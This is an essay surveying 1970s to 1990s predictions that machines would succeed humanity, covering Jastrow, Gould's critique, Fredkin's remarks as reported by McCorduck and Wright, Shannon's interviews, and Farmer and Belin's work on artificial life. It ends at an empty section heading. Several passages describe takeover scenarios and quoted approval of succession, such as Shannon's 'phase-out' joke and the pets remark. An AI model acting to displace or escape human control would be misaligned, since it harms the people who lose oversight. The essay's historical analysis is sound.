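Turner (1973), reviewing Kemeny's *Man and the Computer* for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, found the book convincing because it made no radical assumptions about computers. Kemeny thought that by 1990 every home could have a computer for the price of a black-and-white television, connected to a national network that needed only nine large machines. People could use it for news, shopping and education, and would no longer have to crowd into cities to do business. He saw the hard problems as sending, storing and finding information. He was also unenthusiastic about artificial intelligence, because he thought the 1960s had shown that teaching computers a higher form of intelligence was vastly more difficult than some of its supporters had guessed.

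Here Kemeny recommended a partnership whose terms he thought people could choose, and did not predict succession. In Jastrow's account in Time, the two species depend on each other completely for survival, and the computer, "child of man's brain rather than his loins", becomes humanity's salvation in a world of crushing complexity. Kemeny may have made grander claims by 1978, but the talk of salvation sounds more like Jastrow.

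After describing the partnership, Jastrow predicted that it "will not last very long" because, he said, computer intelligence was growing rapidly while human evolution was almost over.

That explanation isn't sufficient, because partners in a symbiosis don't have to be equals. The fig tree in Licklider's paper needs its insect however tall it grows. In Kemeny's symbiosis, people supply the electricity and the spare parts and build the next computer. A computer that became a thousand times better at reasoning, but still couldn't repair a power line, would need people as much as before. Machines could do without people when they could run the power stations and factories themselves, which takes physical ability as well as reasoning. Jastrow may have assumed that enough reasoning power would solve that problem too, and perhaps it would, but he didn't argue for it.

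He was also less definite in the interview, where he said that people might continue to serve the silicon brain while it served them. Whether the machines continue to need people matters more to the people than to the machines, because by then, on Jastrow's account, society will be too complex for people to run alone.

### The 1990s and the million years

Jastrow's "not very long" is hard to pin down because his essay gives two timescales, about two decades for silicon to begin to match the brain and about a million years for the new species. He can sound like an alarmist or like someone describing the remote future, depending on which figure is quoted alone.

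The figures refer to different events. Jastrow expected machines built by people to match the brain's compactness and reasoning power in the 1990s. The million years is the time needed to produce a species that surpasses humans as humans surpassed *Homo erectus*. He seems to have taken that figure from the human past, since he also gave humanity's age as a "mere million" years. The two forecasts are consistent if he meant that the process would begin in the 1990s and finish a million years later.

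On this reading Jastrow does not contradict himself, but his reasoning is still muddled, because the million years cannot come from his own figures for computers. At tenfold every eight years, a machine that equals the brain in 1994 is a thousand times as powerful by 2018. A million years at that rate would be 125,000 successive tenfold gains, which no physical device could achieve. Growth would no doubt slow long before then, but his figures give no reason to think that a silicon species would need a million years to get well ahead of people. Jastrow had argued that the successor would be silicon because computers improve so much faster than living things do, yet he timed its arrival by the pace of living things.

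The figure of a million years makes more sense as part of Jastrow's argument about other planets. He needed only to show that older civilizations had had plenty of time to leave biology behind, and a million years is a thousandth of a billion. Ten million would have worked as well. He presumably chose a cautious round number for that purpose, and it's a mistake to treat it as his estimate of how long people have left.

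In the interview he was even vaguer about the end. After describing the machines of 2000, he asked what would happen in the thirtieth century, or the fortieth. He said the sun had 6 billion years left, and he doubted that the highest intelligence on the planet would remain biological over so long a period. This is a much safer prediction than either of the others. It allows succession at any time in the next several billion years, so many people who would dismiss the date in the 1990s could accept it.

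### A triumph without a war

Richard Ballad's interview for Penthouse is the best evidence of whether Jastrow liked the prospect, because Ballad asked him about values directly. Afflictor reprints selected exchanges from it with breaks between them, so an answer may have lost a qualification that followed it in the magazine. The reprint also has a few typing errors. For example, the "new forces of life" with which humans might form a union are presumably new *forms*.

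Ballad asked whether ethics, morals and spirituality would be irrelevant to the silicon beings. Jastrow said not at all, but then talked about beauty. He said the beings might have aesthetic perceptions far beyond human imagining, though without a large baggage of emotions. He explained that human taste in music and words had helped our ancestors survive on the African savanna and had nothing to do with today's needs. This may be right, but it doesn't answer Ballad's question, because a being with fine taste can still treat people badly. In these exchanges Jastrow doesn't say how the silicon beings would behave toward anyone.

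When Ballad asked what purpose such beings would have, Jastrow admitted that he didn't know what their "kicks" would be. He suggested that they might be driven by curiosity, take pleasure in something like music and art and in a search for order and harmony in the universe, and understand physical reality better than people do. He qualified nearly all of this with "may". As an astronomer, he was describing what he himself most admired, so his answer comes close to a reason for approval. That reason would hold even if no humans were left, since the understanding would be the machines' own.

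Jastrow probably meant to be reassuring when he likened the machines' triumph to that of the mammals over the dinosaurs, since he ruled out a war. But in his own later account, the mammals came out at night for 100 million years and moved into the daylight when the dinosaurs disappeared. They did not outdo the dinosaurs at anything while both were alive. If machines triumph over people in the same sense, they will take over after people have disappeared for some reason unrelated to machines, rather than push people aside.

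That can't be quite what he meant, because elsewhere in the interview machines catch up with people by improving, without any catastrophe. He seems to have intended the comparison to show only that the later arrival becomes dominant without a fight.

He then called the outcome "the next stage of perfection". This, along with his admiration for the beings' likely understanding of the cosmos, is fair evidence that Jastrow approved of succession, at least in that conversation. He expressed no regret, but he did not recommend succession either. He never told anyone to build the machines, or to build them sooner, and he talked throughout as if they were coming anyway.

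### A new brain on top of the old

*The Enchanted Loom* (Jastrow 1983), first published in 1981, retold the history of life as a history of the brain. Early fishes had a small brain with three compartments, for smell, vision and balance. Reptiles inherited this plan, with a command post between the smell and vision compartments that controlled their instincts for sex, food and fight or flight. Mammals kept those instincts and added one for looking after their young. They were nocturnal, so the part of the brain that handled smell grew. When they later became active by day, the same part gained circuits for vision and grew further. In humans it became the large cerebral cortex that now surrounds the old command post.

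Jastrow pointed to the hypothalamus as evidence that the older layers of the brain still work. A tiny electric current in this walnut-sized region can produce anger or fear. He concluded that each person has something like two mentalities in one body. Reason, located in the cortex, usually controls behavior, but it competes with instincts that go back to the reptiles.

Nature built the new brain on top of the old, and Jastrow predicted that "a still newer and greater brain" would join the cortex in the same way and work with it. The form of life that resulted would follow humanity and be as superior to humans as humans are to the ancient forest mammal.

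Here the human cortex survives inside the successor, as the reptile's instincts survive inside us, whereas the essay in Time described a separate species. This still counts as succession if the new layer is artificial and leads the thinking, but it would be odd to call it replacement, since nothing has been removed. If the analogy holds, human reason would always be present in the new creature but usually overruled, roughly as hunger and temper are in us.

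Toward the end of the book, Jastrow went further and imagined a bold scientist transferring the contents of his mind into the metallic lattices of a computer. The scientist then lives in the machine, free of "the weakness of the mortal flesh", and could do so forever. Jastrow thought this must be "the mature form of intelligent life in the universe". Roszak (2000) quotes the passage, with cuts, in *From Satori to Silicon Valley*. A critic of the idea, he saw it as an old wish to escape the body.

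Whether this is replacement depends on a premise that Jastrow stated in half a sentence, that "mind is the essence of being". If it's true, the scientist survives in the computer and humanity has not lost a member. But suppose the machine reads the contents of his mind without damaging his brain. There are now two of him, or one of him and a very good copy. The man with the original brain will still grow old and die, and it's not obvious why he should feel that he has been saved. If the procedure destroys his brain instead, the computer ends up in exactly the same state. Someone who thinks the computer was merely a copy in the first case should presumably think so in the second, and will say that machines have replaced a human being. Someone who thinks a person is a pattern that can be in two places will say that he survived in both cases.

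Mind transfer also weakens part of Jastrow's earlier case. In 1978 he had argued that the successor would not be human because the skull limits what a human brain can hold, but a mind that can leave the skull no longer has that limit. He had told Penthouse that a silicon brain could be as large as anyone liked, and if a human mind can live in one, it can presumably grow along with it. Human evolution would then not be a nearly finished chapter, and people could hope to keep up with the machines by joining them. The essay and the book therefore offer rather different futures, and praise for one doesn't necessarily apply to the other. In the book, "mature" and "liberated" describe a human mind inside a computer, while the "next stage of perfection" in the interview was a silicon being with no human emotions.

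Kirkus Reviews' 1981 review of *The Enchanted Loom* emphasized the partnership more than the takeover. The reviewer described the book as forecasting that humans and artificial intelligence would form a symbiosis in the not too distant future, then together seek out older civilizations that had already done the same. The reviewer called this baroque conjecture and wished for more facts and less fancy. Jastrow had earlier written that the partnership would be short, but he had also allowed for a lasting one in the 1978 interview. He may have changed his mind, though it's more likely that he never settled on one view.

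### Gould's review

Stephen Jay Gould opened his April 1982 review in The New York Review of Books by conceding that the revolution was already under way. He had decided this while looking at shop windows on Fifth Avenue, which were full of watches that played baseball and $10 calculators a thousand times better than the $400 one he had bought ten years earlier. He thought Jastrow's chapters on computers were provocative and "conceivably correct in outline", though they took up fewer than thirty pages and other people had said much of it before.

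Gould accepted Jastrow's argument about size. Jastrow held that brains reached human ability mainly by adding neurons and connections, so a computer with enough parts might do the same. A computer built from vacuum tubes would have had to be several times larger than New York to match even an australopithecine, a small-brained early relative of humans, but chips removed that difficulty. Gould disputed the old saying that adding circuits can never produce real insight, arguing that adding more of something can change its nature. Heating water to 50 degrees Celsius does not make it half boil, and doubling a computer's size may let it do more than keep accounts twice as fast.

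This supports Jastrow's view that machine intelligence is possible but weakens his forecast of when it would arrive. If abilities appear suddenly at some threshold, nobody can predict their arrival from a smooth curve of computing power without knowing where the threshold is. In 1978 nobody could have learned that from experience, because nobody had yet built a machine that could think like a person.

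Gould objected to the rest of the book, which presented the computer as the almost inevitable next step in the history of life. He quoted Jastrow's inference that, if the past is any guide, "mankind is destined to have a still more intelligent successor", and countered that computers do not breed. Biological lineages change because organisms reproduce with small errors and natural selection keeps some of the results, whereas computers change because engineers redesign them.

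The computer industry does have its own form of selection, since engineers copy designs that sell and abandon those that don't. But a forecast based on that selection needs evidence from the industry, and the history of fishes and reptiles would add nothing. The industry's evidence would show that computers tend to improve in whatever ways customers pay for.

Gould's more important objection was that there was no trend toward intelligence for Jastrow to extend. Life is a bush with millions of branches, most of which show no increase in intelligence. Bacteria and blue-green algae were the only organisms for five-sixths of the history of life, and they looked much the same at the end as at the beginning. Jastrow had called this period "some three billion years of invisible progress", a description Gould evidently thought needed no rebuttal.

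Jastrow may have cared only about the branch that led to people. Gould answered that our affection for it is understandable, but the branches that led to aardvarks, anchovies and artichokes are just as long. Even the human branch did not climb smoothly, but had long stretches of stability and several lucky escapes. If the primates had died out in the Cretaceous extinction, or the dinosaurs had survived it, nobody would be praising brains. Gould suggested that horses might instead have taken good legs as the measure of progress.

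Jastrow's account of monkeys made evolution look neater than it was. He had written that monkeys finished evolving 30 million years ago, while the ape went on evolving, grew heavy and came down from the trees. Gould pointed out that there are more than a hundred species of monkey, and that they are the most widespread and successful primates. The apes are down to about five species and, apart from their human descendants, are dying out. Relative to body size, the small talapoin monkey has a larger brain than any ape.

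Gould also objected to Jastrow's claim that animals in any line of descent tend to grow larger because large animals are safer from attack. The most careful study Gould knew of, on fossil clams, found that about one lineage in six had grown larger and the rest had stayed the same size. Other recent work suggested that such increases were consistent with random change, since lineages with small ancestors have more room to grow than to shrink.

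The last point can also help Jastrow, though Gould didn't use it that way in the review. Suppose a hundred lineages start with no intelligence, and each occasionally moves up or down a step at random, but never below zero. After a long time, more of them will be near the bottom than anywhere else, but the most intelligent will be far above where it began, even though nothing pushed it upward. So the highest intelligence on Earth could have risen over time even though Gould is right about the bush. This would support a mild version of Jastrow's claim, that humans are probably not the most intelligent thing that will ever exist. It would not support "destined", because the leading lineage can also die out and leave a less intelligent animal in the lead. It would also give no reason to expect that a more intelligent successor would be a machine.

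Jastrow saw a direction in the history of life that most paleontologists didn't. Gould suspected a "theological bottom line", since Jastrow's book asked whether a history with so clear a direction could really be undirected. In *Scientist Caught Between Two Faiths*, a Christianity Today interview from the same year, Jastrow called himself an agnostic. He said science could not comment on purpose, because nobody can find the purpose of a series of events by looking within it. But he found it hard to believe that chance alone had led from simple molecules to people, and he thought a history of mere accidents would rob humanity of its dignity.

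Gould had already dealt with the point about chance in a footnote to his review. In Darwin's theory, chance supplies only the raw material, and selection determines what survives. A monkey typing at random will never produce the *Aeneid* if it has to start afresh each time, but if it can keep every letter that lands in the right place, it will eventually type the opening words and then the rest.

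Gould's suspicion about Jastrow's motives is plausible, but the forecast doesn't depend on it. A trend could exist with no purpose behind it, or a purpose could have been complete once humans appeared. In the Christianity Today interview, Jastrow was very taken with the idea that the universe seems to have been designed for people to live in. That idea fits poorly with his expectation that something else would soon have the highest intelligence.

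### The case without the fossils

The million years and the claim that a successor is due rely on the history of life, but the rest of Jastrow's argument is about engineering. Computers had become about ten thousand times more powerful in three decades and showed no sign of stopping, while the brain was not getting any bigger. If thinking needs only enough circuits, suitably connected, then machines will at some point think better than people. Gould, who rejected nearly everything else in the book, was prepared to believe this part.

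The engineering argument has its own weak points. The growth might have stopped, more circuits might not have been enough, and Jastrow gave no estimate of how far the machines had to go. These are reasons to doubt his date more than his conclusion, since a forecaster can be wrong by decades about when something will arrive and still be right that it will. They don't affect his point about carbon chauvinism, which didn't depend on a trend. If a machine can think, only habit leads people to assume that humanity's successor must be biological.

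Jastrow's argument about the partnership between humans and machines is weaker. He showed at most that the machines would become the cleverer partner, not that they could do without humans, so his reply to Kemeny fails even if every figure in the essay is correct.

Gould preferred to see the change from carbon to silicon as a real break in the history of the Earth. He drew on the historian Bruce Mazlish, who had added a fourth blow to the three that Freud said science had dealt to human pride. Copernicus had removed people from the center of the universe, Darwin had shown that they were animals, and Freud had shown that they didn't know their own minds. Now they might have to admit that a board of silicon chips could outthink them. Gould called the chips "the agents of our future irrelevance" and ended by warning that the lesson in humility might be followed by oblivion. He took the prospect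 of succession about as seriously as Jastrow did but was much less optimistic about it.

His reading of the fossils also undercuts Jastrow's praise for the machines, since a "next stage of perfection" requires a series of stages, and a new branch on a bush is not a stage in a series. Jastrow could still have praised the machines for their possible understanding of the cosmos, but he could not have cited the worm, the reptile or *Homo erectus* in support.

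## Edward Fredkin's remarks to Pamela McCorduck, 1979

Edward Fredkin believed that all thinking is information processing and that a machine can do it as well as a brain. He expected machines to become so much better at it than people that people would bore them.

*Did the Universe Just Happen?*, Wright's 1988 profile in The Atlantic Monthly, describes Fredkin's unusual route into computing. Fredkin left Caltech in his second year, flew fighter planes for the Air Force, and learned to program in 1956, when the Air Force sent him to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. He next worked for Licklider, who thought he was probably a genius. Fredkin then made a fortune from machines that read film into computers, bought a Caribbean island, and in his mid-thirties became a full professor at MIT without a bachelor's degree. By the time McCorduck published *Machines Who Think* in 1979, he had also run MIT's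 main computer-science laboratory.

### Dull company

In *This Could Be Important*, a memoir of her life among AI researchers, McCorduck (2019) recalls that Fredkin expected mature AIs to find humans dull and thought they might keep people as pets. She dates the remark to more than forty years earlier, which fits the period when she was interviewing people for her history. She paraphrases the remark rather than quoting it.

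Machines keeping people as pets would be a clear case of succession in which humanity survives. Butler had imagined something similar, but his machines needed people for repairs and so had a reason to treat them well. Fredkin's machines would keep people only because they liked having them around, and they might not if they found people dull. His "maybe" matters because he was much less sure what the machines would do with people than that they would be far ahead of them.

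In the memoir, McCorduck follows the remark with the film *Her* (2013), in which the AIs get bored and leave instead of conquering people or keeping them. That outcome is different because people are again the cleverest beings on Earth once the machines have gone.

The remark is a prediction, without a judgment about whether the outcome would be good. "Dull" describes how people would seem to something much cleverer, not how much they are worth. Most adults find a toddler's conversation dull after an hour or so, but they still value toddlers.

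### Three remarks often attributed to Fredkin

People also credit Fredkin with ranking AI alongside the origin of the universe and the origin of life, supposedly on a BBC program in 1983. He said something close to this in the BBC's *Scientist, Edward Fredkin on historic significance of AI* (1982), a clip of just under a minute with a transcript. Its catalog entry dates the footage to 21 March 1982, and the file name includes "horizon", the title of the BBC's long-running science series.

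In the clip, Fredkin names three great events: the creation of the universe, the appearance of life and the appearance of artificial intelligence. He calls the first "obviously the biggest and most important event" and the third "equal in importance", presumably meaning equal to the appearance of life. He also describes AI as a kind of life, very different from the existing kind and capable of intellectual achievements that people can hardly imagine.

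Fredkin's list leaves out human beings, but he was listing new kinds of thing, and humans are one example of life. Because he leaves them out, the clip contains no forecast of what will happen to humans, including whether machines will replace them.

An event can be important without being good, like the extinction of the dinosaurs. Nearly four decades after profiling Fredkin, Wright (2026) took a similar view of the scale of AI in *The God Test*, calling AI a major threshold in the history of the planet. He also traced the history of the word "awe", which once meant terror and gradually came to mean wonder. He thinks the people most frightened by AI and the people most excited by it have noticed the same enormous new power.

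Fredkin sounds closer to wonder in the clip. His remark about intellectual achievement is mild praise for the machines, similar to Jastrow's hope that they would understand the cosmos. It is some evidence that he was glad such machines would exist, though he could have been glad and still wanted people to stay in charge of them.

Another remark often credited to him is that people need not mind machines outthinking them any more than they mind machines outlifting them, but no reliable source for it has turned up. Clarke had already made the comparison in his 1968 essay for Playboy. He wrote that people no longer get upset when machines are stronger or faster than they are, and he thought it irrational to resent a rational machine. At the time, he wrote, a computer in California was playing chess against one in Moscow, and both were playing so badly that he was sure no human was helping them.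 He expected a computer to become world champion eventually, and expected skeptics to reply that chess had never involved real thinking.

Comparing thinking machines to cranes is a good answer to wounded pride, since people aren't ashamed that a crane can lift more than they can. But a crane's driver decides what it lifts, so people can hand over all the lifting and still decide what goes where. They can't keep that role if they hand over all the thinking, because deciding what goes where is part of thinking. A company that lets machines do all its thinking has replaced its managers. Cranes also put dockworkers out of work, which gave them a better reason to object than pride.

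The third remark is that advanced machines would talk among themselves in ways that people could not follow. Again, no reliable source has turned up to show that Fredkin said it. Turing had already joked in 1951 about intellectuals struggling to understand what thinking machines were saying. The idea fits what McCorduck remembers, since machines that found people dull would presumably prefer to talk to each other. But this is weak evidence that Fredkin said it, because people tend to misattribute remarks to someone who seems likely to have made them.

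### Mind as pattern

Wright gives the fullest account of the outlook behind these remarks. Fredkin told him that the three great philosophical questions were what life is, what thinking is, and how the universe works. He believed that information helps to answer all three. DNA stores information in digital form, and a natural process turns it into a creature, so a mouse is "a big, complicated informational process". Thinking is also information processing, at another level. Wright adds that Fredkin believed intelligence could be mechanized without limit and had put up a $100,000 prize for the first chess program to beat a world champion.

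Fredkin's theory, which he called digital physics, was that the universe is a computer. He modeled it as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off in step, all following the same rule. Under the first really interesting rule he found, a cell is on if an odd number of the five cells made up of itself and its four nearest neighbors were on one step earlier. If only one cell is lit at the start, that cell and its four neighbors are lit after one step. After two steps, the middle cell is still lit, the neighbors have gone dark, and the four cells beyond them have come on. The screen now shows five separate copies of the original lit cell.

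Fredkin held that space itself is a three-dimensional grid of this kind, and that an electron is a pattern of bits moving across it. Hayes noted in *Computational Creationism* that Konrad Zuse, who built some of the first computers, had a similar idea. The London Review of Books' *Three Scientists and their Gods*, a review of the book in which Wright also wrote about Fredkin, traced the controversy to his insistence that the universe *is* a computer, since many scientists were happy to say that atoms process information. The physicist Richard Feynman and Fredkin's friend Minsky both admired his mind but did not believe the theory. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who also studied cellular automata, recalls in *Programmer of the Universe*, a memoir of Fredkin, telling him countless times that twentieth-century physics ruled the idea out.

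The forecast about machines doesn't depend on digital physics, since Fredkin could be wrong about electrons and right that brains process information. The theory still helps explain his thinking, because it takes the idea that materials don't matter about as far as it can go. According to Wright, Fredkin thought it made no difference whether the computer that ran the universe was electronic or made of sewage pipes and manhole covers. In his theory, the same rule would produce the same patterns, and people are patterns. Even a carbon atom was "a certain configuration of bits, not a certain kind of bits". Jastrow complained of people who thought that only carbon could support intelligence, but Fredkin didn't consider carbon a basic material at all.

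On this view, whether a mind is made of cells or chips matters no more than whether a novel is on paper or on a screen. That removes one reason to regret succession, that machines are made of the wrong material, but it isn't a reason to welcome succession. Moving a novel from paper to a screen loses nothing that most readers care about, but destroying the only copy to make room for a longer and better novel does lose something, whatever the new one is printed on. If people are patterns, a world of machines that are not copies of people no longer contains those patterns. Fredkin's outlook is therefore more comforting for Jastrow's scientist, who moves his own mind into a computer, than for people replaced by a separate kind of machine.

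The outlook also provides no basis for deciding what is worth preserving. If everything is information, then so is gravel, and being an information process doesn't make a person or a machine any more valuable than gravel. Deciding which processes matter, perhaps the happy ones or the ones that understand something, takes an ethical judgment that physics doesn't supply. Fredkin doesn't seem to have expected physics to supply it. He told Wright that the informational view was one more way of modeling reality and that not everything was best seen through it.

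Others, including the Oxford mathematician Roger Penrose, have rejected the premise about thinking. Penrose decided to publish his doubts after he saw Minsky and Fredkin make very confident claims for computers on television. He relied on Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He argued that mathematicians can see the truth of such statements, so their brains must be doing something that no program does. The usual reply is that the theorem applies only to consistent rules, and nobody knows that human reasoning is consistent. Penrose's argument is mainly about how brains work. If he is right, machines can't surpass people by running the same process faster, but they might still get better results in some other way.

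Fredkin's theory also raises a doubt about his own forecast. He stressed that with many programs, the only way to find out where they lead is to run them. He told Wright that even an all-powerful God would have to work through every step to learn how the universe would turn out. If history is a program like that, it's hard to see how Fredkin could know that machines would outgrow people.

Fredkin could have answered with another of his rules, an early one that lit a cell only if all four of its neighbors had been lit. Under that rule, a single dark cell spreads until the whole screen is black, which anyone can predict without running the program. So some outcomes are predictable in outline even in a universe that is a computer. The claim that everything is information doesn't settle whether succession is one of them. That depends on facts about people and machines, such as how badly people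 want cleverer machines and whether anything is likely to stop people from building them.

### The reporter and the storyteller

Fredkin's best-known remarks about machines and people reached the public through McCorduck, who chose them from longer conversations. She never pretended to be neutral. She subtitled her 1979 book a personal inquiry, and her notes in the table of contents make her sympathies fairly clear. In them she calls the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus the bitterest critic of artificial intelligence and mentions with some relish that a computer walloped him at chess. She presents him as so committed to his view that he finds only what he expects to find. But she says the same about scientists committed to the opposite view, and in one of her last chapters she asks whether people should create artificial intelligence at all.

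By 2019 McCorduck had become comfortable with machines succeeding humanity. She writes in the memoir that humans will endure, though perhaps not as the dominant species, and that this position might one day belong to "our non-biological descendants". She looks forward to having smarter minds around, though she admits this may be too optimistic, and complains that the frightening scenarios make it sound as if people have no say in what happens. This approval is hers, not Fredkin's, but his remark about pets appears a few paragraphs earlier in the same chapter, so a careless reader could easily attribute her cheerfulness and the word "descendants" to him.

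McCorduck included Fredkin's remark about pets and his advice to take more care over safety, although an optimist might be expected to leave out whatever makes AI look sinister. That is a reason to trust her account. Any distortion is more likely to come from interviewers' tendency to remember vivid lines better than careful ones. If she left out part of what Fredkin thought about machines and people, it was probably the duller and more cautious part.

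Wolfram, who knew Fredkin for forty years, remembers him telling long, colorful stories with a showman's flair and "supreme, almost-childlike confidence". In one, Fredkin said that he asked Linus Pauling, his chemistry teacher at Caltech, a question after class, and that Pauling puzzled him by mentioning a metal called niobium. Later that day, he read in a newspaper that Pauling had just returned from Europe, where he had chaired the committee that gave the metal that name. Wolfram found that the decision dated from 1949, about three years earlier, and that Pauling had not been specifically involved, although he had been to London shortly before the school year began.

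Wright noticed that Fredkin's illustrations changed while his point stayed the same. Fredkin liked to compare his evidence for digital physics to the tracks of an animal he had not yet caught, which was Bigfoot one day and a duck another. He also often talked about God, but when Wright took this literally, Fredkin explained that he was only using God to get the idea across.

The pets may likewise be an illustration of how wide the gap between machines and people would be. If so, the remark is not evidence of whether Fredkin expected the machines to be kind owners. There is much stronger evidence that he believed in the gap itself. He expressed versions of that belief to McCorduck in the 1970s and to the BBC in 1982, and in 1988 Wright found him still convinced that intelligence had no mechanical limit.

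Fredkin probably didn't change his mind later either, though the evidence is mostly his temperament. Wolfram first met him in 1982 and argued with him about physics for years without any effect. Every few years Fredkin announced that he had found the electron, Wolfram explained why it couldn't work that way, and Fredkin started telling an unrelated story.

### Care for everyone's safety

Wright's profile gives one reason to suspect that Fredkin would have been pleased to see machines take over. He was a lonely child, and other boys refused to have him on their teams even when they were a player short, but he remembered always getting along well with machines. When he finally had a computer to himself, he thought it was perfect. He told Wright that a correctly written program works, whereas a person given correct instructions may or may not follow them.

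Fredkin loved computers because they did what he told them. A machine clever enough to find him dull would have no particular reason to obey him. In that respect, the successors he predicted would have been more like the boys picking teams than like the computer he loved.

Keckler (1988), in *In the Country of the Blind*, a review of Wright's book for The Harvard Crimson, mentions a rumor that Fredkin was the model for the gloomy, reclusive computer expert in the film *WarGames* (1983). That character has withdrawn to an island and sees no point in trying to save humanity from extinction. The rumor is poor evidence about Fredkin's opinions, and apart from the island the likeness isn't close. Wolfram remembers him as joyful and always busy with some new scheme.

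Fredkin advised McCorduck to go on working on artificial intelligence, but with more care for everyone's safety. The resigned expert would have had no use for this advice, because asking for care makes sense only if people can change how things turn out. The advice also counts against reading Fredkin's remarks as simply welcoming machine successors, since someone who thought any cleverer successor was an improvement would have little reason to worry about who got hurt.

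The other half of the advice brings Fredkin closer to recommending succession than Jastrow ever came. He wanted the research to continue and helped to pay for it, while expecting it to end with machines far ahead of people. But a person can recommend something without recommending everything they expect to follow from it, just as a doctor who prescribes chemotherapy expects the patient to lose hair but doesn't want that to happen. Fredkin's case is less clear-cut because the machines' intelligence was the aim of the research, and he admired it. He could have regarded the loss of humanity's place as a side effect, and his concern for safety suggests that he did not want people to suffer as a result.

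It's less clear how precautions could protect people once the machines were as far ahead as he expected. A pet's safety depends on its owner's goodwill, which the pet can't enforce. Precautions would have to shape what the machines wanted while people could still influence them. Good had raised this difficulty in 1965, when he made everything depend on the first ultraintelligent machine being docile.

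## Claude Shannon, artificial-life researchers and Vernor Vinge, 1987 to 1993

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, also said he could visualize a time when humans would be to robots what dogs are to humans. In answer to a different question, he said he was rooting for the machines. Neither question was about machines taking over. A popular version of the quotation joins the two remarks, which makes it sound as if he wanted people to end up as dogs.

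### What Shannon was rooting for

In *Profile of Claude Shannon*, an interview for the magazine Omni, Liversidge (1987) asked Shannon whether he found it depressing that chess computers were getting so strong. Shannon had written a pioneering paper on computer chess in 1950 and had once bought one of every chess machine in a Los Angeles store. He said he wasn't depressed, and that he was rooting for machines and had always been on their side. His wife Betty remarked that some people got very angry when he said that.

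A little later, Liversidge asked whether Shannon could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, very easily. He saw no limit to what machines could do, and he could visualize a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". Before making that comparison, he had himself raised the question of whether machines would replace people. He called it a hard question and said he didn't know the answer, but he wouldn't be at all surprised if they did.

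Shannon's exact wording is also less certain than the popular version suggests. Omni printed a slightly different text, which Wikiquote's *Claude Elwood Shannon* appears to reproduce. In that version, Shannon laughs after saying he is rooting for the machines, and he says machines *will* be doing almost everything better than people within a century or so. In Liversidge's other text, this only "may be possible". An editor may have removed the hedge, so the sentence is not reliable evidence of how confident Shannon was.

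The two remarks had merged by the week after Shannon's death in February 2001. Fehlinger (2001), in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*, forwarded a note to a mailing list that ran them together, with the remark about dogs first. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* later joined them with an "and". TechRadar called the result a warning in the headline but interpreted it in the article as a picture of companionship and mutual love.

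Shannon's fondness for machines easily passes the three-times test that Minsky's former associate gave Horgan. The Rational Walk's *A Mind at Play* (2023) quotes his formal Kyoto Prize speech of November 1985, in which he said he had "great hopes" for machines that would rival or even surpass the human brain. He expected machines to walk, see and think as well as people by 2001. Liversidge visited him soon after he got home from the speech.

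*The Man-Machines*, a chapter of Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's biography of Shannon, collects more such statements. Shannon told Vogue in 1963 that machines would in the long run be "a boon to humanity", and that the point was to make them so as rapidly as possible. He told a later interviewer that people would invent smarter, longer-lasting machines with replaceable parts, "and so we're no longer useful". He thought the human body was terribly designed by comparison, since surgeons could cut pieces out but had nothing better to put in.

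Shannon made the harshest statement in 1984, when he listed four goals for artificial intelligence to reach by 2001. One program should become world chess champion, another should have a poem accepted by The New Yorker, a third should prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and the "most important" should pick stocks well. Reaching these goals, he wrote, could begin the "phase-out" of a stupid and militant human race in favor of a friendlier species, the computer. Soni and Goodman think he was only half joking. He does give a reason to welcome the change, which is that computers would fight less and waste less, but he probably didn't mean it as a serious proposal, since he ranked picking stocks above proving the Riemann hypothesis.

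Shannon took a milder view in November 1989. In *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, Horgan asked whether he worried about machines taking over some human functions. Shannon said he wasn't really worried about a takeover, and that "so long as we build them, they won't take over". But he also told Horgan it was plausible that machines would be beyond humans in a few decades, so he evidently thought they could be cleverer than people without being in charge of them.

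This fits poorly with his comparison of people to dogs, since dogs aren't in charge of their owners. Shannon may have changed his mind, but it seems more likely that he meant the comparison to cover only intelligence and friendship, which Liversidge had asked about. His statements show that he predicted machines would surpass people, was glad of it and wanted to speed it up, but only one joke suggests that he wanted people to lose control or disappear.

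However, his reason for not worrying was weak. Building something doesn't guarantee control over it, and "so long as we build them" doesn't cover machines built by other machines.

### A definition of life that includes computer viruses

The physicist Doyne Farmer, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the lawyer Alletta Belin wrote a paper for a symposium in honor of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had asked the participants where their efforts would lead in fifty to a hundred years. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, answered that a new class of organisms would probably emerge in that time. Humans would design the first ones, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else. The two expected the emergence of these organisms to be the most significant event since human beings appeared.

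They had to explain how something artificial could be alive. No single property seemed to them to pick out all living things and nothing else, so they listed eight that living things tend to have:

- A living thing is a pattern and not a particular piece of matter. The body replaces most of its cells many times, and the same person remains.
- It reproduces, or related organisms do. (Mules are alive but sterile.)
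- It stores a description of itself, as organisms do in DNA.
- It turns matter and energy from its surroundings into its own structure and activity, or borrows another organism's ability to do so.
- It responds to its surroundings or anticipates changes in them.
- Its parts depend on each other. Breaking a rock in two makes two rocks, but breaking an organism in two often kills it.
- It survives small disturbances.
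- Its lineage can evolve.

Farmer and Belin called the list incomplete and imprecise, and they treated life as a matter of degree. Their test case was the computer virus, which copies itself, carries its own description, and uses the computer's electricity much as a biological virus uses a cell's chemistry. It does badly only on the last two properties, because a random change to its program nearly always destroys it and it evolves mainly when programmers rewrite it. They therefore considered computer viruses partly alive, and expected that someone would eventually make one that could evolve on its own.

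Farmer and Belin's list of eight properties of life doesn't include intelligence. A program could have all eight and be no more intelligent than a bacterium, so the arrival of artificial life would not in itself mean that machines had succeeded humanity. Their forecast of succession rests on a separate claim that economic and political pressures would push artificial organisms to become more sophisticated until they equaled or surpassed humans. That is plausible for products that people buy for their intelligence, but the paper contains little argument for it.

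Some of their possible successors were genetically engineered organisms, including people, which they counted as artificial life. They doubted that anyone would volunteer to have smaller children to save the planet's resources, but they expected many volunteers if parents could simply and reliably make their children more intelligent. In that case, genetically engineered people, rather than machines, might succeed present-day humans.

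### Inheriting what the parents learned

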